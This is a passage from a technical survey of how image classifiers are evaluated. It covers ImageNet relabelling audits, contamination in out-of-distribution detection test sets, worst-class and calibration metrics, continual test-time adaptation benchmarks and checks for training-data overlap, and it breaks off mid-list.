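Crowd workers struggle with the pictures that strong models still get wrong, many of which show similar species or ambiguous objects. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) therefore reviewed such mistakes themselves in *When does dough become a bagel?*. They first tested ViT-3B, a transformer with 3 billion parameters that was pretrained on Google's JFT-3B collection and then trained on ImageNet. The test used about 20,000 pictures from the validation set, for which Shankar and colleagues had already recorded all labels they considered acceptable. ViT-3B reached 96.3% accuracy and made 676 apparent mistakes.

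In 221 cases, the model had made a prediction that nobody had judged before. The five reviewers each assessed all 221 and discussed every disagreement before a final vote. Sometimes a single reviewer noticed evidence that changed the outcome. In one picture, the model had identified a yellow car without a taxi sign as a taxi. The reviewers recognised the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same car model and licence plate design.

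After a second round that covered the older cases too, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) no longer counted as mistakes. Either the prediction was correct or at least debatable, or the original label had a problem. The model's accuracy rose to 97.9%. The reviewers sorted the other 378 into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock classified as a sundial |
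| An object outside the class list that resembles a listed one | 14.3% | A chinchilla classified as a hamster |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer |
| An unusual example of its class | 7.9% | A stove classified as a hamper |

They also rated how severe each mistake was. A mistake is major if a person who understands the classes would find it obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a "jigsaw puzzle." Minor mistakes are subtler, such as confusing two breeds of large white dog. About 41% of the mistakes were major, so label problems do not explain all the errors that strong models make.

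The reviewers then examined a second model, Greedy Soups, which scored 98.1% on the revised labels, only 0.2 points above ViT-3B. But 198 of its wrong answers were again new predictions, and the reviewers found that 92 of these were correct or involved a faulty label. This raised its accuracy to 98.6% and its lead to 0.7 points. Correcting labels after reviewing only one model's mistakes therefore gives that model an advantage over later ones. The problem also affects shifted test sets. Of 100 ViT-3B mistakes sampled from ImageNet-V2, 47 were not actually mistakes.

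Vasudevan and colleagues did not review images for which the models predicted the original label, even though some of those labels must be wrong too. Their review could so raise a model's score but hardly ever lower it. Rating severity also requires judgement, and the reviewers were not specialists in dogs or wildlife.

ImageNet-M contains 68 of the 155 pictures on which ViT-3B made a major mistake. They are the ones on which at least three of four differently trained models made a major mistake. The set is small enough for a person to inspect every error, and a future model should be able to reach 100% on it. ViT-3B gets none right because the pictures were selected from its mistakes. Greedy Soups gets 19 right, and a CoCa model that was not used in the selection gets 42.

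As with ImageNet-A, the way the pictures were selected distorts comparisons between models. Most older networks, as far back as AlexNet, get 10 to 25 pictures right, about as many as Greedy Soups, although they are far less accurate overall. The set is also too small to separate models with similar scores, since a score of 42 out of 68 has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. It is more useful for examining individual pictures than for ranking models.

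### Audits from 2024 to 2026

Relabelling efforts often contradict each other. Kisel and colleagues compared the published corrections in 2024 and found that several studies had reviewed 57% of the validation pictures, but that all the reviewers agreed on the labels for only a third of the set. Each study interpreted unclear classes in its own way.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes ReImageNet, a new relabelling of all 50,000 validation pictures. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes. They studied the pictures in each class and agreed on a definition before they labelled anything. Then they drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight, with suggestions from several models. A third of the pictures show objects from more than one class. The original label is wrong for 6,036 pictures, or 12%. Of these, 2,763 show one other class, 1,387 show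 several other classes and 1,886 show no ImageNet class.

The new labels can change which model scores higher. On pictures with at least one valid class, EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's labels, beats SigLIP2-g, trained on captioned images, by 87.1% to 86.7% under the original labels but loses by 88.2% to 89.0% under the new ones. Multimodal language models gain the most, 5 to 6 points, while EVA-02, the strongest ImageNet-trained model, gains almost nothing. Some of the advantage of ImageNet-trained models therefore comes from having learned the original labels' quirks. However, the new scoring is more lenient, because it counts a prediction as correct if it names any object in the picture.

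Trained annotators make mistakes too. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that annotators rechecked 2,972 pictures whose original labels they had overruled in an earlier, partial version of this relabelling. They saw four candidate answers in random order, without being told where each came from: the original label, their own correction and the predictions of two models. For about half of the pictures, they adopted the answer of GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, either alone or together with their own. Among pictures with a single corrected label, 50.6% of the corrections turned out to be completely wrong. Corrections therefore need as much checking as the labels they replace, although the original labels were not necessarily right either, since the correct answer was often a third class.

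Keeping only the pictures that models fail on raises the share of wrong labels among photographs too, not just among generated pictures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this by filtering the ImageNet validation set with 66 classifiers and checking the results against ReImageNet. The relation is

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the full set, f is the share of pictures that pass the filter, c is the share of wrongly labelled pictures that pass it, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the pictures that pass. Guo leaves out pictures on which the annotators were unsure, which gives π = 11.1%. The filter passes the 1,892 pictures on which all 66 classifiers failed, so f = 3.8%. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, so θ = 61%. The formula gives c ≈ 21%, whereas fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled pictures pass. Only 11% of the pictures that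 passed were correctly labelled and showed a single class, as a designer of a hard test would want.

Careful selection by hand can prevent this. One annotator who could not see the labels found that about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, with a confidence interval from 5% to 16%, so its error rate appears no higher than ImageNet's. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Guo reports that 32% of those taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Yet rescoring models with corrected labels changed the best accuracy on these pictures by only about one point and moved none of the top ten models more than two places.

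*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* also estimates errors in other test sets without relabelling them. It uses pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g give the same answer. That answer contradicts the new labels 2.57% of the time on ImageNet pictures from ImageNet-A's classes, and contradicts ImageNet-A's own labels 14.80% of the time. If the two models agree on a wrong answer equally often on both sets, the difference implies at least 433 label errors among ImageNet-A's 7,500 pictures. The same calculation gives at least 436 errors in ImageNet-V2 and 2,861 in ImageNet-Sketch. But the models probably agree on wrong answers more often when pictures are unusual or were chosen to fool models, so these numbers are not strict lower bounds. They are most useful for deciding which set to check by hand first.

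### Measuring the detection of unknown objects

The out-of-distribution pictures in a detection test set have no class labels to check, but each is implicitly labeled "unknown". A detector gives every picture in the test a score that should be higher for known classes than for unknown objects. The simplest score is the probability that a classifier assigns to its top class.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen known picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counted as half, so random scores give 50%. If three known pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two unknown ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the known picture scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%.

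The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate is the share of unknown pictures a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known pictures. Lower is better. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while this rate uses only one and is closer to what a user would experience with a detector that rarely rejects familiar objects.

Both measures are inaccurate if some of the "unknown" pictures contain known objects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 supposedly unknown pictures show a known object. An ideal detector recognises these objects as well as it does in ordinary pictures, so it accepts about 95 of the 100 and rejects the other 900. Its measured false-positive rate is then about 9.5% instead of 0%, and its AUROC is 95% instead of 100%.

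A worse detector can even appear to beat the ideal one. Suppose a detector overlooks small objects and accepts only 50 of the 100, but also wrongly accepts 27 of the 900 truly unknown pictures. Its measured rate is 77 out of 1,000, or 7.7%.

### Known objects in common test sets, and NINCO

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that this problem was widespread. The researchers inspected 400 random pictures from each common test set and left out unclear cases. Here are some of the results:

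| Test set | Pictures with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category was a mistake because it overlapped with an ImageNet class. The "hayfield" category in Places overlaps with hay, and most of the fungi in Species count as mushrooms. In other cases the category was fine but individual pictures contained an ImageNet object, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures or oranges hanging behind a flying fox. Comparing class names can reveal overlapping categories, but finding these objects requires looking at the pictures.

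On Species, removing the contaminated pictures lowered the false-positive rate of the simple top-probability score by 25.6 points. It lowered the rate by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a picture's internal representation lies from those of the known classes. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the better method's advantage. More than 85% of the Species pictures counted as false positives for one strong detector contained a known object.

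To replace these sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They first checked each candidate class against WordNet, Wikipedia and biological classifications, and rejected it if it fitted any of the names of an ImageNet class. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because one of the names for ImageNet's Bornean species is just "orangutan". They then looked at every picture themselves, with a model's five most likely ImageNet classes listed beside it as a reminder. They removed unclear cases, pictures in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible, and pictures that did not show the labelled object itself, such as pictures of animal tracks.

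NINCO is clean but still difficult. With the best combination of model and method, the false-positive rate averaged 27.5% over the 64 classes, but it varied widely between them. This detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which models often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. The researchers chose the classes to be varied and challenging, so the average does not estimate how often a detector would fail in use, but it can still support fairer comparisons between detectors. With the same model, ViM had worked best on the older sets, but the Mahalanobis method worked best on NINCO.

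Researchers still use both kinds of test. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls NINCO reliable because people inspected each picture, and also describes ImageNet-OOD, a hand-curated set of 31,807 pictures. But it also recommends ImageNet-O, although Bitterwolf and colleagues had found known objects in a fifth of that set's pictures.

### New classes or just a new style?

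Even a set without known objects can measure the wrong thing. If all the pictures of known objects are photographs and all the pictures of unknown ones are drawings, a detector can get a perfect score by recognising drawings. It would then reject a drawing of a known dog and accept a photograph of an unknown animal, such as a chinchilla. In *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) tried to separate detecting unknown objects from detecting a change in style. They took unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that known and unknown pictures come from a similar source and differ mainly in what they show.

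The benchmark has an easy and a hard set of unknown classes. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), explains how they chose them. For each candidate class u, they added up its distances in the WordNet hierarchy to all 1,000 known classes k:

D(u) = Σₖ d(u, k)

They sorted the candidates by this sum and picked two sets of 1,000 classes, a hard set close to ImageNet's classes and an easy set far from them. A detector that does well on the easy set but badly on the hard one can recognise a very different kind of object but not a close relative of a known class.

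Adding up all the distances can misrepresent difficulty. Suppose the known classes are nine dog breeds and a bagel. A doughnut might be 2 steps from the bagel and 12 from each dog, a total of 110. A jackal might be 4 steps from each dog and 12 from the bagel, a total of 48. The doughnut would be rated much easier than the jackal, although NINCO's results show how often models mistake doughnuts for bagels. Using the distance to the nearest known class would avoid this problem, but classes that are close in WordNet don't necessarily look alike.

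The benchmark also breaks the workshop's correctness rule. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of the pictures they checked from the hard set and 53.4% from the easy set. One of the "unknown" classes is the rainbow lorikeet, though ImageNet has a class for lorikeets. Drawing both groups from related collections helps keep style constant, but someone still has to inspect the pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues published cleaned samples of the sets they examined, and a detector's results on those are easier to interpret.

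### A procedure for checking a new test set

For large submissions, the workshop's reviewers planned to look at random samples and some models' worst mistakes. The later audits suggest how to do both checks and what to add.

1. **Inspect a random sample.** This is the only step that gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If 20 of 400 pictures have wrong labels, the rate is about 5%, give or take two points. If 300 pictures contain no error, the true rate is probably below 1%. Builders who select pictures because models fail on them should draw the sample after the selection.
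2. **Inspect the worst mistakes of several strong models.** For known classes, these are confident predictions that contradict the label. For unknown objects, they are the pictures to which detectors give the highest scores. The models should differ in their training, and the reviewers should also see some pictures that the models got right, so that corrections can lower scores as well as raise them.
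3. **Ask several people to judge each doubtful picture independently.** They need written class definitions, examples of similar classes and the option to answer "unclear". Model suggestions help people notice objects, but they should appear in random order and without their source. Disagreements call for discussion or, for difficult species, an expert. Pictures that remain unclear are best left out of a detection test.
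4. **Publish the corrections.** Each change to the labels should produce a new version of the test set, with the old version still available. Vasudevan and colleagues recommend that researchers also publish their models' raw outputs, which makes it possible to rescore old models without running them again. Guo asks developers to report accuracy on the original and corrected labels side by side.

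## Choosing metrics beyond average accuracy

Two models with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. One may misclassify a fifth of the pictures in every class, while the other misclassifies nearly all the pictures in a few classes. Users may also want to know whether a model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, or whether it stays accurate through months of changing weather. Answering these questions requires other metrics, which can be misleading in their own ways.

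### The worst classes

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes*, argue that a reliable system should have no area of severe failure, however good its average. Their workshop contribution proposes a range of worst-case metrics that researchers can compute on existing test sets. Four simple metrics of this kind start from a model's results on each class:

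- Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on the pictures of any one class. The accuracy within a class is also called its recall.
- The lowest-decile average is the mean accuracy of the 10% of classes on which the model does worst.
- The harmonic mean of K class accuracies a₁ to a_K is K / Σ(1/aₖ), which low values pull down more than an ordinary mean.
- Worst-class precision looks at the model's answers instead of the labels. For each class, one takes the pictures that the model assigned to it and computes the share that belong there, then reports the lowest share.

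*No One Left Behind*, which deals with training data whose classes differ greatly in size, recommends the lowest per-class recall and the harmonic mean because a class with zero accuracy barely affects the average. If nine classes have 85% accuracy and a tenth has 35%, the ordinary mean is 80% and the harmonic mean is 74%. Precision also matters because a model can raise its recall on cats by answering "cat" whenever it is unsure, which makes its "cat" answers less reliable.

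Accuracy can differ widely between classes even when each class has the same number of training images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies ranging from 62.5% for cats to 91.4% for automobiles under standard training. The paper's proposed method raised average accuracy over the ten classes by 4 points, but the average doesn't show that accuracy rose by 9.1 points for cats and only 0.7 for automobiles.

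CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so chance explains little of that gap. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class, so chance partly explains its lowest class accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in all 1,000 classes, the measured accuracy of a class has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. The chance that a given class scores 60% or less is about 0.09%, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 61%. On average, the lowest class scores about 60%. On ImageNet-V2, with ten images per class, the lowest would score about 33%.

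Averaging the lowest 100 classes reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the same example, their average is near 70% by chance, though it varies less between test sets than the single lowest score. Choosing the lowest 100 classes on half of the pictures and measuring their accuracy on the other half, as with ObjectNet's rooms, removes the bias, and their average becomes 80%. The second half contains 2,500 pictures from these classes, so the standard error is below one point. However, 25 pictures per class are too few to identify the weak classes reliably, so the result may be higher than the model's accuracy on its true worst 100 classes.

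Labelling errors can also cause a low score. A model that recognises kayaks perfectly would get none of ImageNet's mislabelled "canoe" pictures right, so its worst-class accuracy and harmonic mean would both be zero, whatever its accuracy on the other 999 classes. Anyone reporting these metrics should therefore look at the pictures in the lowest-scoring classes first.

Grouping classes into superclasses, such as dogs or birds, gives larger samples than single classes do. Bitterwolf and colleagues extend some of their metrics to superclasses to show whether a model is exceptionally bad at one kind of object. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, Wen, Rios and colleagues (2022) formed ten superclasses of 7 to 116 classes each from part of ImageNet. With 50 pictures per class and 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points for the smallest superclass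 and 0.5 for the largest.

A strict superclass score requires the exact class, such as the right breed of dog, while a lenient one accepts any class in the superclass, so the two can differ greatly. Wen and colleagues found that networks mostly confused classes within a superclass and rarely across superclasses. The lenient score would therefore be high for most models, and its few failures deserve attention because they include mistakes like calling a dog a bird. But a superclass of 116 classes can still score well when a model does badly on one of them.

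The classes in a test set may not match the groups on which a model fails. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses chosen attributes to define subpopulations and measures performance on the worst one of a given size. If the only attribute is the class and all classes are equally large, the worst 10% of ImageNet is the 100 classes with the lowest accuracy. If the attributes include the time of day and the camera, the worst group could be photographs taken at night by one camera, which nobody had thought to test. The result depends heavily on the choice of attributes. If they uniquely identified each picture, a model with 80% accuracy would score zero on the worst 20%, because that group would consist entirely of its mistakes.

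### Calibration

Calibration concerns what a model's confidence is worth. If a classifier gives its top class a probability of 90% on each of 1,000 pictures, it should be right on about 900 of them. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n test pictures into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pictures n_b in bin b:

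ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here is an example with 1,000 pictures and three bins:

| Bin | Pictures | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 200 | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Medium confidence | 300 | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 3 points |
| High confidence | 500 | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 5 points |

The ECE is 10 points, but overall mean confidence (80%) exceeds accuracy (74%) by only 6 points, because underconfidence in the lowest bin partly cancels overconfidence in the other two. The same cancellation can happen inside a bin and lower the ECE, so the number of bins affects the result. Small bins can raise the ECE instead. In a bin of 25 pictures with a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces an average gap of roughly 6 points, and these gaps don't cancel across bins because the formula takes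 their absolute values.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence is useful for finding mistakes. If a model has 74% accuracy and reports 74% confidence for every picture, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC can measure how well confidence distinguishes them, with correct and incorrect predictions in place of known and unknown objects.

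A model calibrated on ImageNet can become badly calibrated under a shift, since ordinary training does not require its confidence to match its accuracy on unfamiliar images. The expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy. If a shift lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% but mean confidence only from 80% to 70%, the ECE must be at least 20 points.

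A model's confidence can still be informative under a distribution shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 ways of adapting CLIP to its test pictures. The model's top probability had a correlation of 0.916 with accuracy across batches of pictures. Less confident batches tended to be less accurate, so low confidence could help a user notice a drop in accuracy. The model was not necessarily calibrated, though, since a model whose confidence was always 20 points above its accuracy would have a perfect correlation.

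Improving calibration may reduce accuracy. C-TPT, one method in the comparison, is designed to improve calibration by adjusting the text prompts that CLIP uses for each class. Its accuracy averaged 55.6% on four natural shifts, compared with 57.2% for CLIP without adaptation. C-TPT is therefore the worse choice on accuracy alone, but someone who plans to send low-confidence pictures to a human might accept the loss if calibration improved enough.

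### Consistency when the camera moves

Pointing a camera slightly differently should not change how a model classifies the picture. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that it often did. Moving a pattern by a single pixel could produce a very different output, and applying the same imperceptible change to every picture fooled networks about 30% of the time. But the procedure shrank each picture and placed it inside a larger one, a format the networks had not encountered in training, which might explain part of the effect.

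*Lost in Translation*, a workshop paper by Kurscheidt and Hein, was designed to avoid this objection. It uses ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that marks which pixels belong to the object. For each image, Kurscheidt and Hein search for a translation and rotation that make the classifier fail. The search may also zoom, because the whole object must stay in view with no black padding at the edges. Accuracy dropped consistently across a large set of classifiers.

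The search measures worst-case accuracy. A picture xᵢ with label yᵢ counts as correct only if the classifier f is right for every permitted transformation t in a set T:

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over t in T of 1[f(t(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of pictures right at each of ten positions. If it fails on the same pictures at every position, its worst-case accuracy is also 80%. If failures at different positions were independent, its worst-case accuracy would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. SI-Score measures accuracy at each position, which would be the same in both cases.

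Worst-case accuracy can only fall as the search covers more positions, so two results are comparable only if they used the same search. As with ready-made adversarial patches, the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Because users rarely move their cameras in the worst possible way, the drop in accuracy does not estimate how many more errors they will see.

A related metric, consistency, is how often a model's prediction stays the same after the input changes, whether or not the prediction is correct. Measuring it requires no labels, but a model that answers "dog" to everything would be perfectly consistent, so consistency should be reported alongside accuracy.

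Recent models still have this weakness. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, a different paper with the same main title, tested translations that imitate a slight turn of the camera. A one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. A changed representation can still produce the correct label, so the 40% is not an error rate. Some networks are designed to be robust to cyclic translations, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. When a real camera turns, new scenery enters instead, and a one-pixel shift of this kind still fooled these networks 11% of the time. Shifman and Weiss also describe a way of choosing crops that provably reaches any desired level of consistency, with a modest loss of accuracy.

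### Adapting to a shift that keeps changing

Test-time adaptation also complicates metrics because the model changes during evaluation. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts a network on unlabelled test images to make its predictions more confident. It minimises the entropy of the predicted probabilities p, H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has probability 1. This helps as long as most of the confident predictions are right. If many are wrong, the network becomes more confident in its mistakes, and later updates can reinforce them.

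Researchers used to test such methods on each corruption in ImageNet-C separately, starting with a fresh model for each. This reveals little about how the methods would perform on a camera that runs for months. A later test, called CIN-C, joins the strongest version of each of the 15 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images. But it switches abruptly between corruptions of very different difficulty, so a drop in accuracy may only mean that a harder corruption has begun.

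At the workshop, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *CCC*, presented Continuously Changing Corruptions, which avoids both problems by blending one corruption into the next at constant difficulty. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, describe the construction in full:

1. Every picture receives two ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence. Each has a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which gives 21 levels.
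2. To measure difficulty, the researchers applied every ordered pair of corruptions, at every combination of severities, to the same 5,000 validation pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 then classified the results. With 210 pairs and 441 combinations, this took about 463 million predictions.
3. A run begins with one corruption, at the severity that brings the ResNet-50 closest to a target accuracy of 34%, 17% or 2%. These targets define the easy, medium and hard versions.
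4. At each step, the program either weakens the first corruption by 0.25 or strengthens the second by 0.25, whichever keeps accuracy closer to the target. When the first has disappeared, a third begins to replace the second.
5. The stream supplies 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 pictures at each step, depending on the chosen speed, with random crops and flips for variety.

Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as CIN-C. There are 27 runs, one for each combination of three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders of corruptions. The accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 stays near its target throughout, so a lasting decline in an adapting model must come from the adaptation. Press and colleagues say a model has collapsed once its accuracy is below that of the same model without adaptation.

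The table gives the mean accuracy of a ResNet-50 under six of the ten conditions compared. ETA refines Tent by ignoring uncertain and repetitive predictions, and EATA adds a penalty for moving too far from the original weights.

| Method | CIN-C | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
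| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA looks excellent on CIN-C but fails almost completely on the medium version of the longer test. CoTTA also seems safe on CIN-C, although it resets a small random share of its weights at every step to prevent collapse. EATA held up on the ResNet-50, but with a ViT-B/16 transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium version, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. Calibration must also suffer in a collapse, because a model with 3.9% accuracy would be calibrated only if its average confidence were about 4%, and Tent keeps raising confidence.

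RDumb runs ETA but resets the network to its original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures. It beat all the other methods in the table and reached 50.2% with the ViT-B/16 on the medium version. Resetting works because ETA reaches its best accuracy quickly, after about 12,500 pictures, and then declines more slowly. The exact interval mattered little on four corruptions that the researchers had set aside for choosing it. Accuracy was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with resets every 2,000, though it fell to 42.1% with resets every 125.

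A mean over the whole run hides a drawback of the resets. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that one interval is unlikely to suit every stream. The paper proposes a rival method, but both points are reasonable. Resets also do not always help. With a Swin transformer on the hard version, RDumb averaged 8.0% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for no adaptation. It would help to report accuracy in successive windows of the stream, along with the share of windows in which the model did worse than its unadapted copy.

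Real streams may also mix several shifts at once. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a test called potpourri, which mixes images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch in the same batches. On ImageNet-C alone, they found that the weight updates for different corruptions pointed in partly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 would mean the same direction. Their method therefore keeps several sets of adjustments and picks one for each image. With a ViT-B/16, it scored 65.1% on potpourri, compared with 54.2% for the unadapted model, 61.0% for Tent and 63.0% for the best competing method. It took about two and a half times as long as running the model without adaptation.

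Results for one competing method, BECoTTA, show why such a test needs several models and repeated runs. On the ViT-B/16, BECoTTA gained about 5 points over no adaptation. On a ConvNeXt, its accuracy averaged 28.3% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points, compared with 53.9% for the unadapted model.

Models trained on web data can also collapse. Huang and colleagues studied TPT, which tunes CLIP's text prompts on each picture and normally resets them after every one. When they removed the resets, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 pictures and ended near 3%. The order of the pictures can also affect accuracy. In an extreme stream that presents one class after another, most adaptation methods gained little from the repetition, but MOON, which estimates which classes are currently common, reached 71.0%. An unadapted classifier would score the same in any order, so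 results for adapting models should always state the order of the stream.

### Difficulty for people

A model may lose accuracy on a shifted test set because it handles the shift poorly or because the new pictures are harder to recognise, even for people. To separate these causes, the ObjectNet team uses minimum viewing time, the shortest time people need to see a picture to recognise its object reliably. Participants see pictures for different durations, from a brief flash to several seconds, and then choose what each one showed. Researchers can then compare a model's accuracy on original and shifted pictures with the same minimum viewing time.

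Suppose a model gets 90% of quickly recognised pictures right and 50% of those that need a longer look. On an old test set with 80% quick pictures, its accuracy is 82%, and on a new one with 50% quick pictures, it is 70%. The 12-point drop comes entirely from the larger share of hard pictures. If accuracy also fell among pictures with the same viewing time, viewing time would not fully explain the effect of the shift.

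The measure requires many people to judge every picture, and each person can see a picture for the first time only once. The result also depends on the display, the participants and the answer options. Recognising a chair among a few options takes less time than naming a breed of dog, and a person who does not know the breed will fail however long they look.

Human accuracy without a time limit is a simpler reference, but it has the same problem with specialist classes. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to label images from all 1,000 classes in a year-long experiment. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best person overall. But on the 590 classes of objects, human accuracy was still 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet and 11% higher on ImageNet-V2. The models must have made up the difference on the other 410 classes.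 The wider gap on ImageNet-V2 suggests that the new pictures of objects were harder for the models than for people. Models have improved since, so these numbers are now useful mainly as a human baseline.

### Averages and scorecards

Combining several scores into one number makes models easy to rank, but it can hide the differences that the separate tests were meant to reveal. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, an adaptation method called BCA averaged 57.6% on four natural shifts, almost the same as the 57.2% of unadapted CLIP, even though it was 8.2 points better on ImageNet-A and 10.3 points worse on ImageNet-Sketch.

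The same thing happens across different kinds of shift. The table shows accuracy for CLIP and four ways of adapting it. "Other classes" covers ten datasets with classes such as car models, flowers and textures, and the last column is the unweighted mean of the other three.

| Method | Natural shifts | Other classes | Corruptions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% | 48.8% |
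| TPS | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% | 51.9% |
| OnZeta | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% | 52.9% |
| DeYO | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% | 52.4% |
| R-TPT | 59.6% | 64.0% | 4.5% | 42.7% |

TPS, OnZeta and DeYO are each the best of all the tested methods in one category, yet their means are within about one point of each other. DeYO is clearly the best of the three for someone with a noisy camera, but you can't tell this from the mean. Unlike DeYO, R-TPT helps on natural shifts but loses most of CLIP's accuracy on corrupted pictures.

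*ImageNet-X*, which annotates ImageNet pictures with how they vary, for example in pose or colour, found similar trade-offs in training. Randomly changing the colours of training pictures made models more robust to differences in colour and brightness but less robust to differences in pose. If a test set contains many unusual colours and few unusual poses, average accuracy will improve and hide the loss of robustness to pose.

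Every average also depends on how its parts are weighted, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. The potpourri test combines 750,000 corrupted pictures with fewer than 90,000 from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. If every picture counts equally, corruptions make up about 90% of the score. The published results are consistent with equal counting, since adding ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures raised the unadapted ViT-B/16 from 54.2% to 55.9%, as expected if it got about 85% of them right. Giving each source the same weight would measure something different and might change the ranking of the methods.

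Metrics on different scales are even harder to combine. An ECE of 10 points is bad, an accuracy of 10% on a very hard test may be good, and an AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. Mean corruption error rescales errors to make different corruptions easier to compare, but with any rescaling, someone still has to decide how many points of accuracy better calibration is worth.

Zimmermann and colleagues' planned scorecards would avoid this problem by reporting each kind of measurement separately. Within robustness, separating corruptions from natural shifts and showing the lowest score alongside the mean would also help. Models that adapt at test time need another column for running time. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, DiffTPT took 21 seconds per image and TPT took 0.35 seconds, even though TPT was slightly more accurate on natural shifts.

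A scorecard lets readers decide how much each result matters for their own use. For example, a reader may know that their camera will operate in fog every winter but will never need to recognize a drawing. However, a scorecard with dozens of entries also lets developers choose which results to emphasize, and almost any model will come first on at least one. Researchers who want to claim an improvement should therefore say which entry matters for their purpose before they run the test.

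## Checking whether models have already trained on the shift

A sketch of a lobster looks little like the training data of a network trained only on ImageNet, whose annotators rejected drawings. A model such as CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of images scraped from the web, may have seen thousands of sketches. Scraped images also include cartoons, blurry snapshots and heavily compressed JPEGs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that renditions, such as drawings and paintings, make up 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training images and 8% to 14% of LAION-200M, a set of 200 million captioned web images. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are therefore much less of a shift for a model trained on LAION than for one trained on ImageNet.

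Prior exposure can take three forms. Suppose a test set contains a pencil drawing of a lobster:

- **The same image was in the training data,** perhaps with "lobster" in its caption. The model may have memorised the answer.
- **A near-duplicate was in the training data,** such as a cropped copy. The model may not have to generalise much further than in the first case.
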